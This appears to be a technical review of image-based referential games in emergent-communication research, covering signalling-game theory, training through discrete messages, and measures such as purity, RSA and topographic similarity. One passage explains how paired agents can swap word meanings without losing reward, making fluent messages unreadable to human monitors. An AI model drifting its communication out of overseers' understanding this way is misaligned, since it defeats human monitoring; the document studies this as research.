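# Image-based referential games with natural language descriptions: design, difficulty and evaluation

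## How an image-based referential game works

An image-based referential game is a communication task for two players. The speaker looks at a picture and sends a message about it, and the listener uses the message to pick that picture out of a set. The players are usually neural networks, and researchers use the game to find out whether such networks can learn to communicate about what they see. In some experiments, the networks begin with no words and develop their own code, called an emergent language, because the game rewards them for being understood. In others, the networks first learn from photographs with human captions, and researchers then check whether the messages remain English once the networks train for reward. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) describes the one-shot version, with one message and one guess, as a standard benchmark.

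### One round

A round might have four photographs as candidates: a dog on a beach, a cat on a sofa, a bus and a kitchen. A program picks the dog as the target, and the other three are the distractors. The speaker receives the dog photograph and sends a message, which could be "dog on sand" or a string of arbitrary symbols such as 17 4 4 92. The listener receives the message and the four candidates in shuffled order, with no mark on the target, and chooses one. Both players get a reward of 1 if the listener chooses the dog and 0 otherwise.

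Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, set out the rules for the smallest case, with two images and a message of a single symbol. Shuffling the images matters in this case because, if both players saw them in the same order, a symbol could mean "the left one" and the pair would win every round without communicating anything about what the pictures show.

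The listener chooses an image by comparing vectors (lists of numbers). One part of its network turns the message into a vector, and another turns each candidate image into a vector of the same length. The listener scores each candidate by the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, count a round as won when the target gets the highest score. The share of rounds won is the pair's referential success. With K candidates, random guessing wins 1/K of the time, which is half the rounds with two images and fewer than one in a hundred with 128.

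### Lewis's signalling games

The game derives from a model that the philosopher David Lewis published in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis wanted to defend the idea that meaning rests on convention, but Bertrand Russell had remarked that speechless elders could hardly have met in parliament and agreed to call a cow a cow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts. Lewis therefore needed an account of convention that didn't require agreement.

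His model is easiest to follow in an example retold in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020). The sexton of the Old North Church in Boston can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but all he can do is hang lanterns in the tower. Paul Revere can prepare the defence, but he sees only the lanterns. One lantern means land and two mean sea. The sexton's rule determines which sign he sends in each state of the world, and Revere's rule determines how he acts on each sign. Both want the same outcome. Their rules form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither man can do better by changing his own rule while the other keeps his.

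The opposite code, two lanterns for land and one for sea, would have worked just as well. There are also bad equilibria. If the sexton hung one lantern whatever he saw, the sign would carry no information, and Revere's best reply would be to ignore it and prepare for everything. The sexton would then gain nothing by changing what he did. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, use the usual name for this, the babbling equilibrium, and count it among the reasons why it is hard for networks to develop a language from nothing. Between the fully informative codes and babbling are partly useful codes, in which one sign covers several states.

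Lewis assumed rational players who knew a lot about each other. The philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped that assumption in 1996 and showed that natural selection can produce the same signalling. Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that reinforcement learning, or trial and error by individuals, can also stabilise it. Neural networks can therefore play without any beliefs or intentions. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, traces the computer-science work on emergent language back to Lewis's game.

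Revere's code had to cover only two states, but in a game with photographs, the two networks are tested on pictures that neither has seen before, so memorising a sign for each picture won't work. They need signs for features that pictures share, and they aren't told which features to use. In a symbolic game, the experimenter chooses the features in advance by giving the networks a list such as "blue, triangle, shaded" as input.

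### What varies between experiments

The term "referential game" covers many different set-ups, and a success rate means little unless the reader knows which one produced it. Denamganaï and Walker (2020) catalogued the variants in *ReferentialGym* and built software to run them.

The most visible difference between games is the number of candidates. Lazaridou and colleagues used two, Lowe and colleagues ten, and Havrylov and Titov 128. The choice of distractors can matter as much as their number. Experimenters usually draw them at random from the whole collection, so most have little to do with the target. Hard distractors, chosen because they resemble the target, require the speaker to include whatever detail sets it apart, and can change scores considerably.

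Games also differ in what the speaker sees. A speaker that sees all the candidate images can tailor its message to them. If the target shows a dog and the other images show a cat, a bus and a kitchen, "dog" is enough. A speaker that sees only the target must send a message that identifies it among distractors the speaker can't see. Havrylov and Titov use this second setup, which they argue is more realistic and harder to learn. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) uses a repeated game in which both players see all the images and a record of every earlier round, so they can build on wording that worked before.

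Messages range from one symbol to a sentence. The experimenter fixes a vocabulary and a maximum length. Havrylov and Titov were the first to show that networks could develop a code of symbol strings in this game by optimising reward alone. Some games let the listener ask questions before it chooses.

The agents may receive raw pixels, but many experiments instead give them features, which are the internal activations of a vision network trained beforehand. Lazaridou and colleagues passed each photograph through VGG, a network trained to classify images, and used one of its last two layers, the larger of which gives 4,096 numbers per image. *EmCom-Diffusion* (2026) uses a more recent network, DINOv2, and leaves it unchanged throughout training. When agents receive features, much of the visual processing is done before the game starts. According to Denamganaï and Walker, the symbols in the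 2016 experiment tracked general concepts, such as kinds of object, largely because networks like VGG already pick out high-level properties.

Some experimenters show the speaker and the listener different views of the same object so that they can't rely on incidental details of one photograph. Others have the listener reconstruct the speaker's input from the message instead of choosing among candidates. The listener may be joint, meaning that it learns together with the speaker and adapts to its habits, or fixed, meaning that it has already finished training, often on human captions, and no longer adapts.

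### Training through a discrete message

Networks ordinarily learn by backpropagation. The program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. This works for the listener, but it fails for the speaker because the program has to draw the words of the message. The speaker's last layer gives every word in the vocabulary a probability, and the program draws one word. A tiny change in one of the speaker's weights almost always leaves that word the same, so the error does not change and the gradient is zero. The gradient does not exist at the point where a slightly larger change produces a different word. Summing over every possible message would avoid the draw, but with 100 words and 15 positions there are 10³⁰ messages.

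REINFORCE, a method that dates from 1992, gets past the obstacle by treating the message as an action and adjusting its probability. Write θ for the speaker's weights, t for the target, m for the message and R(m) for the reward that follows:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_\theta(m\mid t)}\left[R(m)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim p_\theta(m\mid t)}\left[R(m)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m\mid t)\right]$$

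The equation follows from the fact that the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. The right-hand side requires a derivative only of the log-probability, which is smooth, and not of the reward or the random draw. In practice, the speaker sends a message, the pair plays the round, and the program makes that message more likely in proportion to the reward. Averaged over many rounds, these updates point in the direction that increases expected reward. The update from any single round is very noisy because one reward scores a whole string of words, and because the listener is also changing, so a message that fails now may succeed later. The usual way to reduce the noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the recent average reward, from R(m). Messages that do better than the baseline then become more likely and those that do worse become less likely, while the average gradient stays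 the same.

The second remedy makes the draw itself almost smooth. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick. For each word i with probability πᵢ, draw a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and compute gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ). The word with the largest value of log πᵢ + gᵢ is then an exact sample from the speaker's probabilities. The randomness now sits in the g's, outside the network, and the only obstacle left is the step "take the largest". The method replaces that step with a softmax:

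$$y_i=\frac{\exp\left((\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j\exp\left((\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The result y is a blend of words, and the temperature τ controls how even the blend is. As τ approaches zero, y approaches a single word. Gradients can pass through the blend, but it is no longer a discrete message. Havrylov and Titov point out that real numbers let the speaker convey much more information than a word could. When they switched a speaker and listener trained with blends to discrete words at test time, success fell by as much as 20%.

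The straight-through version keeps the message discrete. The listener receives the single word z, and only the backward calculation pretends that z was y:

$$z=\text{one-hot}\left(\arg\max_i y_i\right),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial\theta}$$

where L is the error. Suppose the speaker gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, and the random draws are 0.5 and 0.8. The sums come to −0.14 for "cat" and 0.58 for "dog", so the listener reads "dog". At τ = 1 the blend behind it is 33% "cat" and 67% "dog", and the error can push the speaker's probabilities either way. At τ = 0.1 the blend is 99.9% "dog". That is a much better likeness of the word that the listener actually read, but the slope through which the correction has to pass is about thirty times smaller.

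The straight-through gradient is biased, meaning that it is somewhat wrong on average. *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) still describes straight-through methods as biased but much less noisy than REINFORCE. In the photograph game, Havrylov and Titov found that REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates. Agents trained with the straight-through method also communicated more successfully, except when messages were one symbol long, where REINFORCE did better. To check the bias, Havrylov and Titov compared the estimated gradient with the true one. After 400 updates, the two formed an acute angle more than 99% of the time, so a step along the estimate also made progress in the true direction.

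Lowe and colleagues' experiments still use the estimator, as does *EmCom-Diffusion*, which lowers τ from 1 to 0.5 over the first 30,000 steps. *CtD* (2026) lists two alternatives to it. One is messages made of continuous numbers, which make training easy but rule out a discrete language. The other is quantised messages, which the speaker produces as continuous numbers and then rounds.

### Why success leaves the language open

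A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of K equally likely candidates takes log₂ K bits, or about 3.3 bits for ten candidates. A string of 15 words from a vocabulary of 100 can carry 15 × log₂ 100, or about 99.7 bits. The English caption game of Lowe and colleagues uses these settings, and other image games have similar spare capacity.

| Game | Candidates | Longest message | Bits needed to pick the target | Bits a message can carry |
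|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lazaridou and colleagues | 2 | 1 symbol from 100 | 1 | 6.6 |
| Lowe and colleagues | 10 | 15 words from 100 | 3.3 | 99.7 |
| *EmCom-Diffusion* | 128 | 8 symbols from 256 | 7 | 64 |
| Havrylov and Titov | 128 | 14 symbols from 10,000 | 7 | 186 |

The comparison is a little unfair to a speaker that sees only the target, because it has no information about the nine pictures its message must rule out. But even then, 17 bits per message would be enough to give a different message to each of the 118,287 training photographs in *EmCom-Diffusion*.

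The speaker and listener can also usually succeed with a less precise message. Suppose the speaker sorts all photographs into 100 equally large groups and sends one word that names the target's group. A listener that knows the groups and guesses among the candidates that fit would pick the target from ten random candidates about 96% of the time. This holds whether the photographs are grouped by content, such as dogs, kitchens and buses, or by average brightness.

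An enormous number of codes can win the game. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) defines a code as a mapping that gives every object a different message, and its software requires at least as many messages as objects. With ten pictures and 100 one-word messages, there are 100 × 99 × … × 91 such mappings, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, and each of them wins every round. English is at most one of these mappings, and it earns no more reward than the others.

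Referential success doesn't measure whether agents that already speak English keep using words as people do. Suppose the speaker sends "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs, and the listener understands both words correctly. If both agents swap the words, the speaker sends "dog" when it sees a cat, and the listener picks the cat when it reads "dog". Every round ends as it did before, so referential success is unchanged, but a person who reads the messages will pick the wrong animal each time.

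Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the corresponding result for the reconstruction version of the game. Let S be the speaker, let L be the listener that rebuilds the speaker's input, and let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of messages. The new speaker applies σ after S, the new listener undoes σ before it applies L, and the two cancel:

$$(L\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ S)=L\circ S$$

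Any score that depends only on how the input compares with its reconstruction is therefore the same for the two pairs, no matter how large the relabelling. An outside reader doesn't have σ⁻¹ and so can't undo the relabelling. A companion result shows that, for this reader, reading relabelled messages with a normal dictionary gives the same score as reading the original messages with a scrambled one.

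The argument proves that agents lose no reward if they both swap two words, but it doesn't prove that they will. A speaker that swapped "cat" and "dog" on its own would lose rounds until the listener adapted, and Denamganaï allows that good scores and readable messages may still correlate across the systems that training actually produces. The argument also applies only if the listener can change. With a fixed listener that learned from human captions, the swap lowers the score immediately.

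### Informativeness and naturalness

A message has two properties to measure, informativeness and naturalness. Informativeness is how well the message lets a listener tell the target from other images. Naturalness is how far the message is fluent human language that means the same to people as it does to the agents. "A photo taken outdoors" is natural but barely helps a listener pick the target from ten holiday pictures. The string 17 4 4 92 may identify the dog on the beach every time for the one listener that learned the code, but people can't understand it.

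Naturalness has two parts, form and meaning, and form is easier to get. Havrylov and Titov considered training a speaker to send strings to which a language model assigns high probability, but warned that this does not tie words to their meanings. The word "red" could appear wherever it would in English and still refer to something that is not red. Similarly, if the speaker and listener swap the meanings of "cat" and "dog", the speaker can describe a sleeping cat as "a dog asleep on a sofa", which is flawless English, and win the round. Neither the success rate nor a fluency test can catch this error, so someone has to compare the descriptions with the images.

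## Two photographs and one symbol: the first neural games with images

In Lazaridou and colleagues' 2016 game, where the speaker sees both photographs, the agents won nearly every round. It was much less clear what their symbols meant, and the later experiments in this section are mostly attempts to find out.

### The game and its two speakers

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues took 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, apple and car, which psychologists had sorted into 20 broader categories, and sampled 100 pictures of each concept. Every round paired pictures of two different concepts chosen at random, so hard distractors were rare. The agents received either the 4,096 VGG features mentioned earlier or the 1,000 numbers from VGG's last layer, one for each kind of object VGG was trained to classify.

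The speaker always received the target first and the distractor second, so the order identified the target. Lazaridou and colleagues compared two speaker designs, both of which begin by turning each picture into a list of 50 numbers. The "agnostic" speaker joins the two lists end to end and computes a score for each symbol from all 100 numbers. The "informed" speaker has small filters that combine the first number for the target with the first number for the distractor, then the second with the second, and so on. The agnostic speaker could in principle do the same, but it has to learn which numbers belong together.

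Both agents learned by REINFORCE for 50,000 iterations, with a vocabulary of 10 or 100 symbols, and then played 10,000 test games.

| Speaker | Numbers per picture | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Referential success | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1,000 | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% |
| Informed | 4,096 | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% |
| Informed | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% |
| Informed | 4,096 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% |
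| Agnostic | either | 10 or 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% |

The informed speaker learned faster and used far more symbols. Some of them could have been synonyms, so Lazaridou and colleagues recorded how often the speaker used each symbol for each pair of pictures and checked how many independent patterns there were. If the symbols had been pure synonyms, there would have been only one or two patterns, but the analysis suggested about 50.

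### Do the symbols match human categories?

Purity, the last column of the table, measures how well the symbols match the 20 human categories. Each object is grouped under the symbol that the speaker uses most often when that object is the target. The objects in a group's most common category count as matches, so a group of ten objects with six mammals has six matches. Purity is the share of matches over all groups, and it would be 100% if every group contained only one category. Because small groups can match by chance, Lazaridou and colleagues also calculated purity after shuffling the symbols among the objects. The informed speakers' purity was 17 to 27 percentage points higher than with shuffled symbols.

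Lazaridou and colleagues report that the agnostic speakers' purity was 15 points above chance, which would put chance at 4 to 6%. That is too low, because two groups have at most two majority categories. Their purity is therefore at most twice the share of the largest category, and a random grouping always reaches at least that share. Chance must then be at least half the observed purity of 19 to 21%, or about 10%. The 15 is probably the chance level, which would make the real margin only four to six points. Lazaridou and colleagues thought the two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things.

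The success rates rule out one simple reading of the symbols, in which the speaker names the target and ignores the distractor. If it did, both pictures would sometimes have the same name and the listener would have to guess. Write P(m) for the share of pictures that get symbol m. The best possible success is then

$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m P(m)^2$$

This comes to 75% for two symbols used equally often and 95% for ten. The agents reached 99% and 100%, so the speakers must have compared the two pictures. Their two symbols might have meant something like "the more animal-like one" and "the less animal-like one", but the agents would have won just as many rounds with "the brighter one" and "the darker one".

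Lazaridou and colleagues tried to rule out codes of the second kind by showing the agents different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. The informed speaker still reached 100%. With 4,096 numbers per picture and 100 symbols, its purity rose from 41% to 45%, which Lazaridou and colleagues call a small increase. But chance purity rose too, and the margin over chance fell from 23 points to 21. With ten symbols the margin rose from 17 points to 19, so the change of game had no clear effect on this measure.

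### Giving the symbols English names

In the last experiment, the speaker switched at random between playing the game and a supervised task, in which it learned to label pictures with 100 ImageNet names. The two tasks shared the layer that turns a picture into 50 numbers, and each of the 100 symbols corresponded to one of the names. Lazaridou and colleagues hoped that the speaker would use the names correctly in the game too, because the supervised task had already organised the shared layer around them. (Later experiments mix the two kinds of training with whole sentences.)

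Success remained perfect, the speaker used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, which was 37 points above chance. In 632 test pairs the target belonged to one of the labelled kinds, and the speaker sent the right name in 47% of these, against 1% by chance. In the other 53% it sent a name that was wrong, or at least not the expected one, and the listener still chose correctly.

People then took the listener's place. For this test, the agents had played with parts of photographs from ReferItGame, a collection in which people had described objects in pictures. Lazaridou and colleagues took up to three pairs of pictures for each symbol, 298 pairs in all, and showed people each pair with the English word for the symbol. Ten people judged each pair, and they chose the target 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If people guessed whenever they didn't understand the word,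 they understood it about 36% of the time.

The test was hard because the speaker usually had no proper word for what it saw. Only 25 of the 298 pairs had human descriptions that contained any of the 100 words. When the speaker sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, all ten people chose correctly, and when it sent "fence" for a patch of land, eight did. However, the 298 pairs included only rounds that the artificial listener had won, so its accuracy on them was 100%, compared with 68% for people. This difference is an early measurement of the gap between informativeness and naturalness.

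### Comparing what the agents see

Purity depends only on which symbol goes with which object. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) rebuilt the game with the informed speaker and examined the lists of numbers that each agent's network computes from a picture. They expected these lists to keep the organisation of the VGG features, in which pictures of similar things have similar features.

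The speaker's numbers can't be compared directly with the listener's, because the third number in one list has nothing to do with the third in the other. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a method from neuroscience, gets round this by comparing similarities. Take two avocados and a telephone. In the VGG features the avocados are close together and the telephone is far from both. If that is also true in the speaker's numbers, the two systems agree about these three pictures, whatever the individual numbers are. In general, let aᵢ be one system's vector for picture i and bᵢ the other's. The RSA score is

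$$\rho=\text{Spearman}\big(\{\cos(a_i,a_j)\},\ \{\cos(b_i,b_j)\}\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i\neq j$$

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and Spearman's correlation compares the order in which the two systems rank the pairs, from most to least alike. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. Bouchacourt and Baroni used 4,610 new photographs, which make more than ten million pairs.

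The agents succeeded in 96 of 100 training runs, each from a random starting point. In those 96, the speaker and listener had an RSA score of 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the VGG features. In the four that failed, the agents scored 0.39 with each other and stayed closer to the features, at 0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener. Four runs are few, but the pattern suggests that the agents moved away from the features to communicate.

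Pictures of the same concept were less alike inside the speaker than in the VGG features it received. In the features, two such pictures were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, but in the speaker only 0.57. Two avocado pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.82 in the features and −0.27 in the speaker, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. These results count against the more innocent explanation that the agents had simply discarded differences within a concept because they never had to tell, for example, one dog from another. That would have made pictures of the same concept more alike in the speaker.

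The game with different photographs helped somewhat but was much harder for the agents. Only 19 of the 100 runs reached Bouchacourt and Baroni's threshold of 80% success. In those runs, the agents scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the features. Pictures of the same concept again moved apart, though only to 1.07. Pictures from the same broad category, such as mammals or furniture, moved slightly closer together.

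### Playing with noise

Bouchacourt and Baroni suspected that the agents were comparing low-level properties of the pictures. To test this, they took agents trained on photographs and, without training them on noise, gave them pairs of random vectors. They drew every number in these vectors from a normal distribution and scaled the vectors to the same length as the training inputs.

| Training game | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
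|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Chance is 50% throughout. The agents in the first row did far better when they both saw the same noise than when each saw a different picture of a dog. Two people would find the dogs easy and the noise nearly impossible. Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had not extracted concept-level information, such as features that would let them recognise a dog or a chair.

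They also swapped the target and the distractor in 1,000 noise pairs and found that the speaker's preferred symbol changed more than 99% of the time. They took this as a sign that the speaker compares the two inputs. This is weak evidence, because a speaker that only named its target would also change its symbol when the target changed from a cat to a bus. A better test would keep the target and replace the distractor, since a speaker that only named its target would then keep the same symbol. The success of two-symbol speakers is stronger evidence of comparison.

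### A penalty for drifting away from the picture

Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, tested whether the problem persisted with better vision networks. Their speaker saw only the target, their listener chose between two photographs of the same category, and both received features from DINOv2. The 1,200 photographs came from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. During training, the agents' representations became more like each other and less like the features. This happened with all 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length they tried, and also when they replaced DINOv2 with CLIP or ResNet, two other pretrained networks. The agents again communicated about noise with above-chance success.

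Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found a problem with topographic similarity, a popular measure of structure in a code, which is high when similar inputs get similar messages. Across training runs, it had a correlation of 0.84 with the RSA score between the two agents. They suggest that orderly messages make it easier for the listener to copy the speaker's view of the pictures. A change to the game could then raise topographic similarity because the agents had become more alike, and a researcher who didn't measure RSA would attribute the increase to the language. The correlation doesn't establish the cause, but it is a good reason to report both measures.

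Their remedy adds a penalty to the usual training error:

$$L_{\text{RSA}}=(1-\rho_{SL})+(1-\rho_{SI})+(1-\rho_{LI})$$

Here ρ is the RSA score, S is the speaker, L the listener and I the input features. The first term alone would not help, since the agents' representations were already similar to each other while becoming less similar to the input. The other two terms keep each agent's representations close to its input.

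The penalty had the intended effect on the representations. All three scores rose and stayed high, success on COCO didn't fall, and topographic similarity increased. But the agents still communicated about noise with above-chance success. They also did no better on Winoground, a set of picture pairs whose captions use the same words in a different order, such as "a tree smashed into a car" and "a car smashed into a tree". Their success there remained above chance but well below their success on COCO.

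Neither failure is very surprising. An agent that copied its input perfectly would have a perfect RSA score with that input, even if it were noise. The penalty applies to the representation of the picture, not to the message, so the speaker can represent the whole scene and still send a symbol for some trivial part of it. The first term also requires access to both agents' internal representations, which Kouwenhoven and colleagues acknowledge is unlike human communication.

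Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, avoid that by removing the shared reward. Their listener accepts a proposed caption or keeps its own, with a probability that depends on how well each caption fits the listener's visual features. The agents developed shared captions that carried visual information. When one agent used DINOv2 and the other a very different vision network, the captions became fewer and coarser, and their structure was closer to one agent's representation of the pictures than to the other's.

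### No concepts, or no need for them?

The noise result supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bouchacourt and Baroni drew. The main counter-evidence is in their own table. When agents saw different photographs of the same concepts, they won 83% of rounds, and even those that had trained only on identical photographs won 72%. Properties of one particular photograph can't explain these scores, so the symbols must have carried something that pictures of the same kind of object share, even if only a typical background.

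Agents that have concepts could also succeed on noise. Suppose both networks contain a good dog detector, which multiplies the input numbers by certain weights and adds them up. The speaker's detector will still give one of two random vectors a higher score. If the listener's detector has similar weights, it will favor the same vector, and the pair will win the round with a symbol that normally means "more like a dog". Kouwenhoven and colleagues offer a related explanation for their own noise result, pointing out that the agents with the penalty had more similar representations of noise (an RSA score of 0.54, against 0.43 without it). A low RSA score with the input doesn't rule out concepts either, because information about dogs could survive in a few of the numbers even if the agents rank similarities differently.

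There is a much better case for the claim that the game doesn't require concepts. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, thought the noise result should not have surprised anyone, because agents can win by computing a hash, a short code derived from low-level image content. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, proved a general version of this point. They assume a speaker that sees only the target, distractors drawn independently, and a listener that can learn any rule. With one distractor, the best speaker is the one that minimises

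$$\sum_m P(m)^2$$

which is the same sum that limits a naming speaker's success. Only the size of each group of pictures appears in it. A speaker could assign pictures to symbols by lottery, and as long as it used the symbols equally often and the listener learned the assignment, no other code would do better. If the listener must instead reconstruct the picture, and its error is the distance from the original, then in every optimal code the pictures that share a message are more alike than random pictures, provided that the speaker can learn at least one such code.

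The choosing game permits arbitrary codes, but training produces codes somewhere between random and sensible. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on drawings of simple shapes and measured how much the pictures that shared a message varied. They varied 18% less than in a random grouping of the same sizes in the choosing game, and 48% less in the reconstruction game.

If the problem with the code comes from the game, changing the game should change the code. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, Mu and Goodman (2021) had the speaker describe a whole set of targets, such as red triangles, to a listener that saw different examples. They scored how well messages matched concepts, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). With shapes, the score was 0.04 in the ordinary game and 0.66 in the new one. With photographs of birds, it rose only from 0.05 to 0.26. The new game was also harder, and success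 on unfamiliar shape concepts fell from 98% to 75%, with chance at 50%.

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021) ran the most direct test in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*. Their agents trained their own vision networks on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and each game used a one-symbol message and 127 distractors. In one version both agents saw identical pictures. In the other, a program cropped, recoloured and blurred the pictures differently for each agent. With identical pictures, the agents succeeded 91% of the time on photographs and 43% on noise, where chance is 0.8%. With altered pictures, they succeeded 82% of the time on photographs and were exactly at chance on noise.

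Dessì and colleagues point out that failing to communicate about noise doesn't prove that symbols have human meanings, so they also trained a simple classifier to name the object in a photograph from the speaker's visual features. The classifier was right about 60% of the time after the game with altered pictures, but less than 5% of the time after the game with identical pictures. The agents trained on identical pictures lacked most of the information needed to recognise objects because they could win without it.

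Agents with a pretrained network have this information from the start, whatever the game requires. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, left such networks unchanged, added small communication layers, and let the agents exchange lists of 64 numbers to pick a target from 64 candidates. These agents were at chance on noise. Kouwenhoven and colleagues' agents, which also had unchanged pretrained networks, were not at chance on noise, but they chose between two pictures and used discrete symbols, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

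Mahaut and colleagues then used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break each message into a few features out of 1,024. The messages closest to one of these features came from pictures of black dogs on white backgrounds, including several breeds and a drawing. When they searched a collection of photographs of places for the same feature, they found people in black clothing and killer whales, mostly against white backgrounds, and no dogs. The feature may therefore not represent the concept of a black dog, even though the first pictures suggested it did.

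## The same game played with attribute lists and with pixels

It is hard to say what a symbol means in a game played with photographs, because nobody has a complete list of what the photographs contain. In a symbolic game, the input is such a list. Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) ran both kinds of game with similar agents and the same training method in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, and their results give some idea of what changes when the input is an image.

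### Objects as lists of attributes

The symbolic game used 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, sofa and car, which people had described with attributes like "has a tail" or "is black". Each concept was a list of 573 ones and zeros, one for each attribute, with about 11 ones. The speaker saw only the target and sent a string of symbols from an alphabet of 100. The listener chose among five candidates, so random guessing would have won 20% of rounds. Both agents learned by REINFORCE on 363 of the concepts, and the other 100 were for testing.

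| Longest message | Different messages | Success, training objects | Success, new objects | Success, random mixtures of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 | 92.0% | 74.2% | 31.2% |
| 5 | 293 | 98.2% | 76.8% | 32.2% |
| 10 | 355 | 98.5% | 81.6% | 42.6% |

The speaker could send 10,000 different two-symbol messages but used only 31, so each one covered about 12 concepts on average. If the 31 groups of concepts were equally large, a listener that picked at random from the candidates in the right group would win about 94% of the time. A better code could therefore add only a few points of reward, which helps explain why training stopped there.

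The results on new objects are the best evidence that parts of the longer messages had their own meanings. In the ten-symbol game, 98% of the messages for new objects were strings that the speaker had not used in training, and the listener still chose correctly in 82% of rounds. A listener that had only memorised whole strings couldn't have done this. But the agents also relied on attributes that usually go together. Success was 47% on objects that mixed attributes in unusual ways, such as a mouse-like animal with wheels, and 43% on objects with attributes picked at random, such as a square, red, furry, metallic object.

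Lazaridou and colleagues also replaced the random distractors with objects that tend to appear in the same photo captions as the target, so that a goat was more likely to come with a sheep and a cow than with a bike and an eggplant. The agents took longer to learn, and in the five-symbol game, the median similarity between objects that shared a message fell from 0.43 to 0.17. Sheep and goats needed different messages because they often appeared in the same round.

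### Topographic similarity

To measure how far similar objects got similar messages, Lazaridou and colleagues used topographic similarity, which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby had introduced in 2006 to study the evolution of language. Take every pair of objects, measure how far apart the two objects are and how far apart their messages are, and correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\text{TS}=\text{Spearman}\big(\{d_X(x_i,x_j)\},\ \{d_M(m_i,m_j)\}\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

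Here x is an object and m is its message. The message distance is usually the edit distance, which is the smallest number of symbols that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. (The 2018 experiment used the cosine similarity of objects instead of a distance, and so reversed the sign of the correlation.)

Suppose there are four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. In an orderly code, their names are ac, ad, bc and bd, with the first letter for colour and the second for shape. In a scrambled code, the same four strings are assigned in the order ac, bd, ad and bc.

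| Pair | Properties that differ | Edit distance, orderly code | Edit distance, scrambled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The orderly code has a topographic similarity of 1, and the scrambled code has one of −0.5. Both give every object its own message, so players win every round with either code.

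In the symbolic game, the score was 0.13 with messages of up to two symbols, 0.16 with five and 0.26 with ten. These scores are low, but the messages had some visible structure. In the ten-symbol game, the messages for 32% of mammals began with the symbols 95 and 10, and those for 36% of vehicles began with 68 and 95. However, untrained agents, which won no more often than chance, also sent somewhat similar messages for similar objects. Neural networks tend to turn similar inputs into similar outputs, so part of the score doesn't depend on training when the input is an attribute list. A fair baseline for the 0.26 is therefore the score of an untrained pair, which would be above zero.

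Ben Zion and colleagues describe topographic similarity as the most common measure of compositionality (the building of messages from meaningful parts), although it has done badly in some recent tests. They point out that synonyms lower a code's score, even though people can describe one image with several quite different captions. In their game with drawings of shapes, agents that chose among 41 candidates picked the right one 62% of the time and scored 0.09 on topographic similarity. Agents trained to reconstruct the picture scored 0.34 but picked the right candidate only 32% of the time.

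### What pixels add

For the pixel game, Lazaridou and colleagues generated scenes that each contained one object, with one of eight colours and one of five shapes. They made 100 pictures of each of the 40 combinations, varying the object's location and the colour of the floor. Each picture had 124 by 124 pixels, or 46,128 colour values. The agents' vision networks started with random weights and learned only from the reward.

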